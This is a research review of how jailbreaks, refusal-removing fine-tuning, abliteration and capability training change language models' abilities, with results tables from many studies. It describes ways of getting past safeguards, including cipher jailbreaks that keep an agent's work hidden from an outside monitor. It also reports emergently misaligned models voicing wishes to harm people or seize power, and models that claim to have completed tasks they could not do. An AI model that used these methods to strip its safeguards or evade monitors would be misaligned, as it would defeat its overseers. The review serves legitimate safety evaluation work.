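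Added length had a less consistent effect on larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini improved on school mathematics. The smallest addition in that experiment was 7,500 tokens, several times what a typical jailbreak added on four of the five tests used by Zhu and colleagues. Length alone could plausibly explain much of the loss on CloningScenarios, but it is a weaker explanation for the losses on the other tests.

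Extra text may also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models wrote shorter reasoning for the same mathematics problems when the prompt contained irrelevant material. The models briefly noted that the material was irrelevant and moved on, with no sign of confusion. A similar effect could help explain why Opus 4.6 lost less at maximum thinking effort, but the paper's experiments did not involve jailbreaks.

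### A larger loss on agent tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tried nine of the jailbreaks, five with ciphers and four without, on 30 open-ended biology tasks. The model had to work as a research agent, using tools, instructing other agents and combining their findings into an answer. The helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average with one, a relative drop of 40%.

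The loss ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak that didn't use a cipher. In one case, Zhu and colleagues think the jailbreak text displaced the task instructions rather than making the model less able. An attacker who adapted the text to the task might avoid much of that loss.

When the researchers first applied the cipher jailbreaks, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain language, where an outside monitor could have spotted it. They therefore told the agent to keep working in cipher throughout, which the question-and-answer tests did not require. Guo, Sleight and Roger found this kind of task difficult for models, and it probably accounts for some of the loss.

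The agent stayed in cipher for only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Staying in cipher throughout might therefore have reduced accuracy even more, although a skilled attacker might find a way to hide the work that reduces it less. Zhu and colleagues present the 40% figure as preliminary for both reasons.

Other agent experiments show that jailbreaking doesn't always cause a large loss of ability. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a simple template barely affected several models' performance, though on easier tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a lightweight jailbreak raised DeepSeek 3.2's score on harmful tasks from 38.9% to 85.3%. Without the jailbreak, the model refused some tasks, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much ability it lost. The loss can be at most 14.7 points, though, because the highest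 possible score is 100%. The same jailbreak raised GPT 5.2's score only from 10.1% to 23.7%, which could reflect continued refusals, poorer performance on the tasks it attempted, or both.

### How far the trend extends

Zhu and colleagues tested models from only one family. They expect other families to follow the same trend but did not check. They work for Anthropic, which makes the models, so they had access to jailbreaks, classifiers and a helpful-only model that outsiders seldom have. But their results are hard to check, because they withheld the full jailbreak templates and the agent tasks are internal to Anthropic. Commercial interest is a less obvious worry, since Anthropic gains little from reporting that its best models keep most of their capability when jailbroken.

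The questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on dangerous ones. They could be larger, because a model that only partly complies with a jailbreak might still leave out dangerous details. They could also be smaller, because an alarming story in the jailbreak prompt might make a model refuse a harmless question, and the study would count that refusal as a wrong answer.

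Anthropic's current classifiers also block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so the average loss of 7.7% mostly comes from attacks that wouldn't work on the hosted model. The loss from the jailbreaks that get through matters more for that model. The blocked jailbreaks are still evidence about models that run without a classifier, if those models respond to them in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues may have reached a different result from Nikolić and colleagues largely because they tested different attacks. In the most damaging attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, a second model rewrote the question, and Zhu and colleagues tested no attacks of that kind. Greater ability may help a model decode a disguised question, but not recover the original after a rewriter has altered it. The sets of models also differed. The three Llama models came from one generation and differed in size, while the Claude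 models also differed in generation and training.

No direct replication on another model family seems to have appeared by October 2026. Much of the newer work measures only how often jailbreaks succeed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded much less often on larger models within the Llama and Qwen families, but two models outside those families did not fit the pattern. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. A stronger model can therefore be easy to jailbreak and also lose little ability when jailbroken.

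Success rates can hide a loss of ability. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but lowered the rate for three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The jailbreaks may have made those models more suspicious, or confused them so much that their answers were no longer harmful, and we can't tell which from the rate of unsafe responses alone.

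Measuring answer quality on open-ended requests would bring back the problem of unreliable graders, and a more capable judge model might not solve it. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that some existing grading methods inflated results more when they used stronger models as judges.

Among recent models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would suit such a replication better than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques against these four models in July 2026. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. The expert-guided search found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but neither search found any for Claude or GPT. Researchers could therefore measure how much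 accuracy Grok and Gemini lose under jailbreaks that work on them. For the other two, they would have to find such a jailbreak first or, as Zhu and colleagues mostly did, measure the loss from attacks that the safeguards would block.

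## What does fine-tuning that removes refusals do to the rest of the model?

Training that removes a model's refusals may also affect its knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and ability to recognise harm. In studies that measured these effects, the damage ranged from almost none to a model that could no longer do school arithmetic.

### Why a little training is enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions on how each predicted harmful answers, token by token. The predictions differed sharply at the start and much less after that. The refusals were also formulaic. One Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

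They also gave the pretrained models, which had never learned to refuse, the first words of a refusal to continue from. Gemma's rate of harmful responses fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the phrase. Models learn in pretraining that someone who begins by apologising usually goes on to decline, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making the apology likely. The training examples rarely teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, because the people who write them don't normally start explaining how to make a weapon and then stop. Reinforcement learning may not teach this either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful text to penalise.

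Fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a compliant answer, so training on such answers changes the opening most. In one run, Qi and colleagues found that six updates to the weights raised a Llama 2 model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the subjects of those responses, so it must already have had most of the ability to answer.

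Later research has explained this weakness and shown that it can be avoided. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly traces the problem to a learning signal concentrated on early tokens. The 2026 paper adds that a model can be diverted partway through a response as well as at the start.

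Other training methods affect more of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training did, and the difference persisted well into the response. This made the models more robust when an attacker supplied the start of the answer, but it doesn't show whether their safety training would survive further training.

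### An internal switch for refusing

The internal mechanism of refusal also looks simple. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared these representations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the study found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

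Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer represent anything along that direction. If the direction represents little besides refusal, the edit should leave everything else the model has learned intact. Arditi and colleagues tested this on the largest model in each of the five families and found that scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points.

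TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was the exception. All five of those models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where declining to accept a false premise is often the right answer. A model edited to stop refusing may become slightly more likely to repeat falsehoods.

Arditi and colleagues said that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals made because the model lacked an ability or needed more information. Some components of refusal also remained after the researchers removed a direction. Wollschläger and colleagues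 found that families of directions can control refusal, according to a review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026).

The same review reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer continues, although it is easy to read only at certain special tokens. Refusal, harm recognition and the knowledge needed to answer are therefore at least partly separate, and a change to the weights could damage one while leaving the others intact.

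### Three ways to remove refusals

The most detailed comparison of these changes comes from Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to imitate compliant answers to harmful requests.
- **Reinforcement learning** gave it only the requests, and a judge model rewarded whichever of its own answers broke safety rules most.
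- **Abliteration** edited the refusal direction out of the weights.

On two sets of harmful requests, all six altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmful compliance, but the three methods had different effects on the models' abilities. The table gives percentage scores on science exam questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

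| Model and version | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | 45.5 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 37.6 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 45.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama, unmodified | 51.8 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama, supervised | 32.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
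| Llama, abliterated | 52.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the Llama model. It no longer solved any of the programming problems, and its score on the science questions, most of which have four options, was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The supervised Qwen model lost less, except at following instructions. Reinforcement learning and abliteration left most scores within about two points of the original, but reinforcement learning cut Llama's TruthfulQA score from 55.0 to 45.0.

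Kabir and Tiganj's results don't establish that supervised fine-tuning is inherently destructive, because, as they acknowledge, they did not match the training conditions. The supervised runs changed the weights in much larger steps, which could by itself account for some of the damage. When they stopped supervised training early, the model complied less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and when they continued, its abilities deteriorated. They also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, although the model was trained on correct answers from the tested subjects.

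### How many harmful answers are any good?

Scores on school mathematics are weak evidence of whether a model would help with a harmful request, so Kabir and Tiganj also tested the models on benchmarks designed to catch harmful answers that are invented or unusable. They recorded how often each model complied and how often a compliant answer passed the benchmark's checks. Multiplying the two rates gives the useful score, here with both rates measured on the same harmful requests.

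| Model and version | Complied | Valid, if it complied | Complied with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified | 23.6% | 84.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | 67.3% | 80.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, abliterated | 68.7% | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama, unmodified | 23.3% | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama, supervised | 46.0% | 67.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 82.4% | 66.4% |
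| Llama, abliterated | 77.6% | 77.4% | 60.0% |

The three Qwen versions are almost equally useful to an attacker on this measure, even though supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's scores by 9 points in school mathematics and 44 in following instructions. General ability tests can evidently overstate how much less useful a damaged model is to an attacker. The damage did matter for Llama, whose supervised version gave valid harmful answers less than half as often as the version trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised version also complied with only 46.0% of requests, despite scoring 4.9 out of 5 for compliance on an earlier set.

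When they complied, the altered models all gave valid answers less often than the original models did. This isn't clear evidence of lost ability, because the original models complied with fewer than a quarter of the requests, probably the milder or easier ones.

### Does an altered model still recognise harm?

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the altered models to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The ratings covered how far each request broke safety rules, how strongly an assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave almost the same ratings as the originals, so they would fulfil a request even though they rated it as dangerous. The ratings from models trained with supervised fine-tuning collapsed. Abliteration weakened the ratings moderately in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

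Measurements inside the models fit this pattern. Internal representations stayed closest to the originals in the models trained with reinforcement learning and moved furthest in the supervised models. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original refusal direction, the abliterated models recovered much of their refusal behaviour, the reinforcement learning models recovered partly, and the supervised models did not recover.

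They then tested whether recognising harm could bring refusals back. Before each model answered, they told it to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and version | Asked directly | Told to consider safety first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
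| Qwen, supervised | 4.8 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 | −2.3 |
| Llama, supervised | 4.9 | 2.5 | −2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj call the supervised models' response "negligible" and conclude that these models don't respond because they have lost their awareness of harm. That description is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, because the supervised Llama model's score fell slightly further than the reinforcement-learned one's and ended lower.

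This also weakens their explanation. If a model must recognise harm to respond to the instruction, the supervised Llama model should have ignored the instruction. The model may have kept some ability to recognise harm that the rating questions didn't detect. Or the extra instruction may have confused an already damaged model, and the grader gave its muddled answers low harmfulness scores. The published averages don't show whether the model refused or tried to help and failed.

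Asking a model about its own safety was no more reliable. In Kabir and Tiganj's examples, altered Qwen models rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, while the unmodified Llama model described itself as more likely to comply than a typical assistant.

### Claims to have done the impossible

A model trained never to refuse may also stop admitting that it can't do something. In one example, an altered model claimed to have completed an external task, though it had no means of acting outside the conversation. Kabir and Tiganj call this "capability-blind compliance" and present it as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

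Their measurements cover a closely related failure, inventing information about things that don't exist. The unmodified Llama model did this in 16.0% of cases, compared with 97.0% after reinforcement learning and 98.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Abliteration lowered the rate slightly, to 12.5%. The unmodified Qwen model did it in 60.8% of cases, and the rate rose to 98.8% after reinforcement learning, 96.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 75.5% after abliteration.

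The failure therefore occurs with supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj note that the supervised models often gave confused responses, whereas the reinforcement-learned models were otherwise competent. This makes the latter's inventions harder to spot. The result also fits the finding that models represent safety refusals differently from admissions of inability. Training that rewards compliance can suppress both, while an edit aimed at safety refusals can leave admissions of inability largely intact, as it did in Llama.

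If a model answers every question, even by making things up, someone seeking dangerous knowledge cannot easily tell which answers are true. But this fabrication is not a dependable safeguard, because further training can reduce it. After a short period of training that rewarded the models for admitting they could not answer, the rate of invented answers fell to 2.0% in Llama and 78.8% in Qwen, and both models remained nearly as compliant with harmful requests as before.

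### The gap grows with model size

Kabir and Tiganj tested only small models. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effects of removing refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, with or without safeguards. The largest model beat random guessing by about twice as much as the smallest did.

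For most of the unmodified models, the combined score for ability and willingness stayed below 0.05 at every size, because refusals offset the larger models' greater knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception that complied more often even with its safeguards in place. Once the safeguards were removed, the score rose with model size, so the safety gap widened. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5.

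Suppose the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests after their refusals were removed. Their scores would still differ, at about 0.52 and 0.81, because the larger model has more knowledge. An evaluator who tested only the unmodified models would see two scores near zero and miss this difference.

The multiple-choice test also failed to detect a drop in performance from fine-tuning. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the written answers, the fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals. Abliterated versions scored about the same as the originals. The drop from fine-tuning was smaller in larger models. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks, which reduced performance less in newer Claude models.

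The loss may have little to do with removing refusals, because answers also got worse after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Fine-tuning on a small training set can change a model's style or the length of its answers, whatever the subject. The test of written answers was short and used trivia, so it can't show how much worse a fine-tuned model would be at explaining a laboratory procedure. But it suggests that fine-tuning can damage a model without changing its multiple-choice scores.

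### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also produce other kinds that were not in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after training on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take power when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike a model that has only lost its refusals, a model with emergent misalignment may volunteer something harmful in answer to an innocent question.

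The effect is real but uneven. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected after the fact, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. When asked what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code said it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code said it would threaten the person with a gun.

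They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before the wider misbehaviour became detectable, which suggests that learning to write insecure code doesn't by itself make a model malicious.

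Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a wider spread. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training, and expressed each change as

**shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

A shift is the increase in a behavior's rate as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so a model that deceived people in 40% of responses before training and 70% afterwards would have a shift of 0.5. Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the larger shifts.

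The two studies disagree about small models partly because they used different training data and questions. Domingues and colleagues found no misaligned answers when they trained their models on insecure code and asked the original eight questions. Training on other datasets did produce misaligned answers, and more specific questions revealed changes that the original eight had missed. Part of the shift may also be lost ability, particularly in Ministral, which lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests.

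*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in the length of the training responses. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), earlier research found that some remedies reduce the misbehaviour, but particular prompts can still bring it back.

### Is a misaligned model more useful to a misuser?

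Fine-tuning that makes a model deceptive probably doesn't make it more useful for dangerous technical work, because that work requires accurate instructions and the model may deceive the person misusing it too. Domingues and colleagues found that deception rose and coherence fell in all eight models they tested. Coherence fell most in Qwen3-8B, by 26.5 percentage points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. A criminal who used a model trained to write insecure code might get malware with flaws that defenders could exploit.

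Emergent misalignment also does not reliably make models help with the most dangerous subjects. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons shifted least of the eight behaviours, by no more than 0.176 in any model and by less than 0.1 in seven of them. Refusal rates changed little overall, and in three models they rose slightly. A model can therefore become more deceptive or abusive and still refuse questions about weapons.

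The answer may be different for harassment or propaganda, where a false or hateful response can serve the misuser's purpose. Abusive content shifted by 0.644 in Ministral but not at all in Qwen3.8-27B. A misaligned model could also harm people without a misuser, if a company fine-tuned it carelessly and then deployed it.

None of these studies gave a misaligned model to people with a harmful goal and measured how far they got. The argument that misalignment makes a model less useful depends on the model becoming less honest and less coherent, and both problems would matter less to someone who can check its answers.

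## Can fine-tuning add harmful abilities that the unmodified model lacked?

Removing a model's refusals gives a misuser access to abilities the model already has, while capability training is meant to add to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both among the things malicious actors can do with open weights. It is easy to show that a fine-tuned model scores higher on a dangerous task, but much harder to show that the training gave it a new ability.

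### Three reasons a score can rise

A model that scores higher on a test of harmful abilities after fine-tuning may have stopped refusing. It may have started using an ability it already had but rarely showed, for instance by reasoning for longer or by putting its answers in the form the test expects. Or it may have learned facts or skills that no prompt could have drawn out of it before. Only this last case is teaching, because drawing out an existing ability is elicitation, whether it is done with a prompt or with training. In the invented example where capability training raised a helpful-only model's score from 80% to 86%, the extra six points could have come from elicitation or teaching.

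If fine-tuning only drew out an ability the unmodified model already had, that model was more capable than its test scores suggested, and someone may find a prompt that draws out the same ability. The risk depends much more on an attacker's data and money if fine-tuning taught the model something new.

How quickly an ability appears during fine-tuning is one clue to whether the model already had it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more training can therefore revive an ability that seemed to have gone. Knowledge that the model never had should take longer to appear.

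A more direct experiment would test a series of versions of the model on the same unseen questions, with the same tools and number of attempts.

| Version | What a gain over the version above it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – |
| Helpful-only model | The model refuses less |
| Helpful-only model with the best available prompts | Prompting draws out more ability |
| Helpful-only model trained on its own best answers | Training draws out ability that prompting missed |
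| Helpful-only model trained on new material | The model has learned something new |

Even the last comparison isn't conclusive, because training on new material about a subject may also help a model use what it learned about that subject in its original training. The best test questions would depend on facts that appear in the new material but not in the original training text. Few researchers can write such questions, because few know everything in that text.

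An attacker can also give the model knowledge that its weights never stored, by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. An experiment that compares the fine-tuned model with the original therefore has to give both models the same tools. If only the fine-tuned model has a web browser, its higher score may be due only to the browser.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

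Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would alter the model first.

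OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods. They also noted that training a model in general science or security skills could make it more dangerous, even if the attacker did not train it specifically for harm.

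The researchers first removed refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tested this helpful-only version in all the later experiments, which makes it possible to distinguish some of the causes of improvement.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. The largest improvement came on a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, where the released model scored 0% and the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

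The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so its score doesn't measure its knowledge. The other models in the comparison also refused, but Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them. The chart therefore compares the released model's willingness to answer with the other models' ability. Treating the 0.0 as a measure of knowledge would make it seem that fine-tuning had taught the model an entire subject.

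The released model seldom refused on the other three biology tests, so removing refusals can't explain much of any improvement there. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to removing refusals and partly to greater ability, but later write that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. The two statements are compatible if much of the added ability was in looking things up.

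The researchers' most deliberate attempt to teach the model a skill had limited success. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers built training data to correct that weakness. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer did not help either.

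They also compared the fine-tuned model with a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two performed about equally well on average. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. (The paper also compares gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, which matters more for deciding whether releasing it added risk.)

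### Why cybersecurity training added so little

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or decodes something to find a hidden string. The model then did slightly better than before on professional-level challenges it had not seen, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still did worse than o3.

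The researchers also tested models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps. They rated four of these networks easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless they gave it hints.

The original gpt-oss scored zero in biology because it refused, but it never refused a task in the cyber tests. Its failure to break into the networks therefore reflects a lack of ability, at least with the tools and number of attempts it had. An evaluator who recorded only the scores could not tell refusal from inability.

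The cyber experiment is also a cleaner test of whether training can add ability, because there were no refusals to remove and the browser contributed little. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something helpful in only 4%. Under these conditions, further training had almost no measurable effect.

Wallace and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes the model made. It misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses affect any long task, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before release, so training on a few hundred hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix them.

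The researchers also tried other methods, including training the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, but none improved the results by more than four percentage points. Allowing more attempts could have a larger effect. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching a copy of some software for weaknesses could make that many tries, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would be hard to hide. Repeated attempts leave the weights unchanged, so a success after 300 failures wouldn't show that the model had learned anything.

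### How far the gpt-oss result goes

The study is good evidence of what one well-equipped team could do with one model in 2025, but it can't establish the most that any attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their tools were basic. They suggest that restoring the hazardous text OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining might have added more capability than their methods did. But few attackers in 2025 had training methods as good as OpenAI's.

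OpenAI also had a commercial interest in finding that its model was safe to release. Outside tests by SecureBio partly address that concern, but their results were somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's own because the fine-tuned model performed as well as o3. Newer open-weight models may respond differently to fine-tuning because they start out more capable and methods of training agents have improved. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

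Few developers seem to have published comparable tests in 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October of that year. Only OpenAI reported testing how its model behaved after tampering. The other nine developers may have run such tests without mentioning them. The survey does not cover models released in 2026.

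Expectations for testing, at least, have risen. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-4.5, one of the nine models without reported tests, has since written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk from altered versions of these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This supports the gpt-oss study's choice of a well-resourced attacker.

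There is still no agreed way to run such a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that rigorously estimating it is an open problem. Part of the difficulty, according to Casper and colleagues, is that the outcome depends on the training data, the training method and many smaller choices, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A developer whose attempt fails therefore can't rule out that a better one would succeed.

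### Learning from a stronger model's harmless answers

An attacker may be able to improve a weak model with help from a strong one, even if the strong one refuses every dangerous request. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on a stronger model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the open models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Abliteration had already removed each open model's refusals, so any improvement must have come from better answers.

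They measured improvement as a share of the distance between the weak model and the strong one:

**share of gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)**

Fine-tuning closed 38.8% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B's original score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it closed 24.7% of the gap. When the training answers came from the newer Claude 4 Opus, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1% of the same gap. An open model can therefore become more dangerous whenever someone releases a better closed model, even if nobody changes the open model's original weights.

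These figures depend on how the answers are graded. An older method counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained, and by that measure Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap. But when Kaunismaa and colleagues planted serious mistakes in good answers, the older method detected only 10.5% of them. Their own method, in which a language model compares the answer with reference answers one stage at a time, detected 50.9%. It agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the term count and 72% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. The lower figure of 38.8% is therefore more credible, but a method that misses about half of serious mistakes could still overrate a model whose chemistry is convincing but wrong.

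The strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was jailbroken for the test because it would otherwise have refused the weapons tasks. If the jailbreak made Claude's answers worse, its score would be too low and the share recovered would look too high. For example, if the weak model scored 2, the fine-tuned model 3 and the jailbroken strong model 4.5, the share recovered would be 40%. If the strong model would have scored 5 had it answered without a jailbreak, the true share would be 33%.

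Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether the jailbreak made the strong model's answers worse, using 20 harmless chemistry tasks that the model could answer with or without it. The model scored 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without it, so the jailbreak evidently did no damage on these tasks. This fits the other evidence that some jailbreaks reduce a capable model's performance little or not at all. However, 20 tasks is a small sample, and a model might still omit details on a weapons task that it would include in a harmless one.

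### Did the weaker model learn any chemistry?

Some of the paper's results suggest that fine-tuning taught the models new abilities, although its title describes the effect as "eliciting". When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same open models on answers the models themselves had written to similar questions, the models improved little or got worse, so practice in writing chemical procedures was not enough. They also controlled the length of the answers, so that a model couldn't score higher just by writing more.

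Harmless answers from more distant subjects helped much less than answers from the same branch of chemistry. Biology answers recovered 16.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the most closely related chemistry. If the open model had only been copying the strong model's style, answers on any scientific subject should have helped about equally. The open model also improved more when it was trained on answers from more capable models, which also suggests that the content of the answers mattered.

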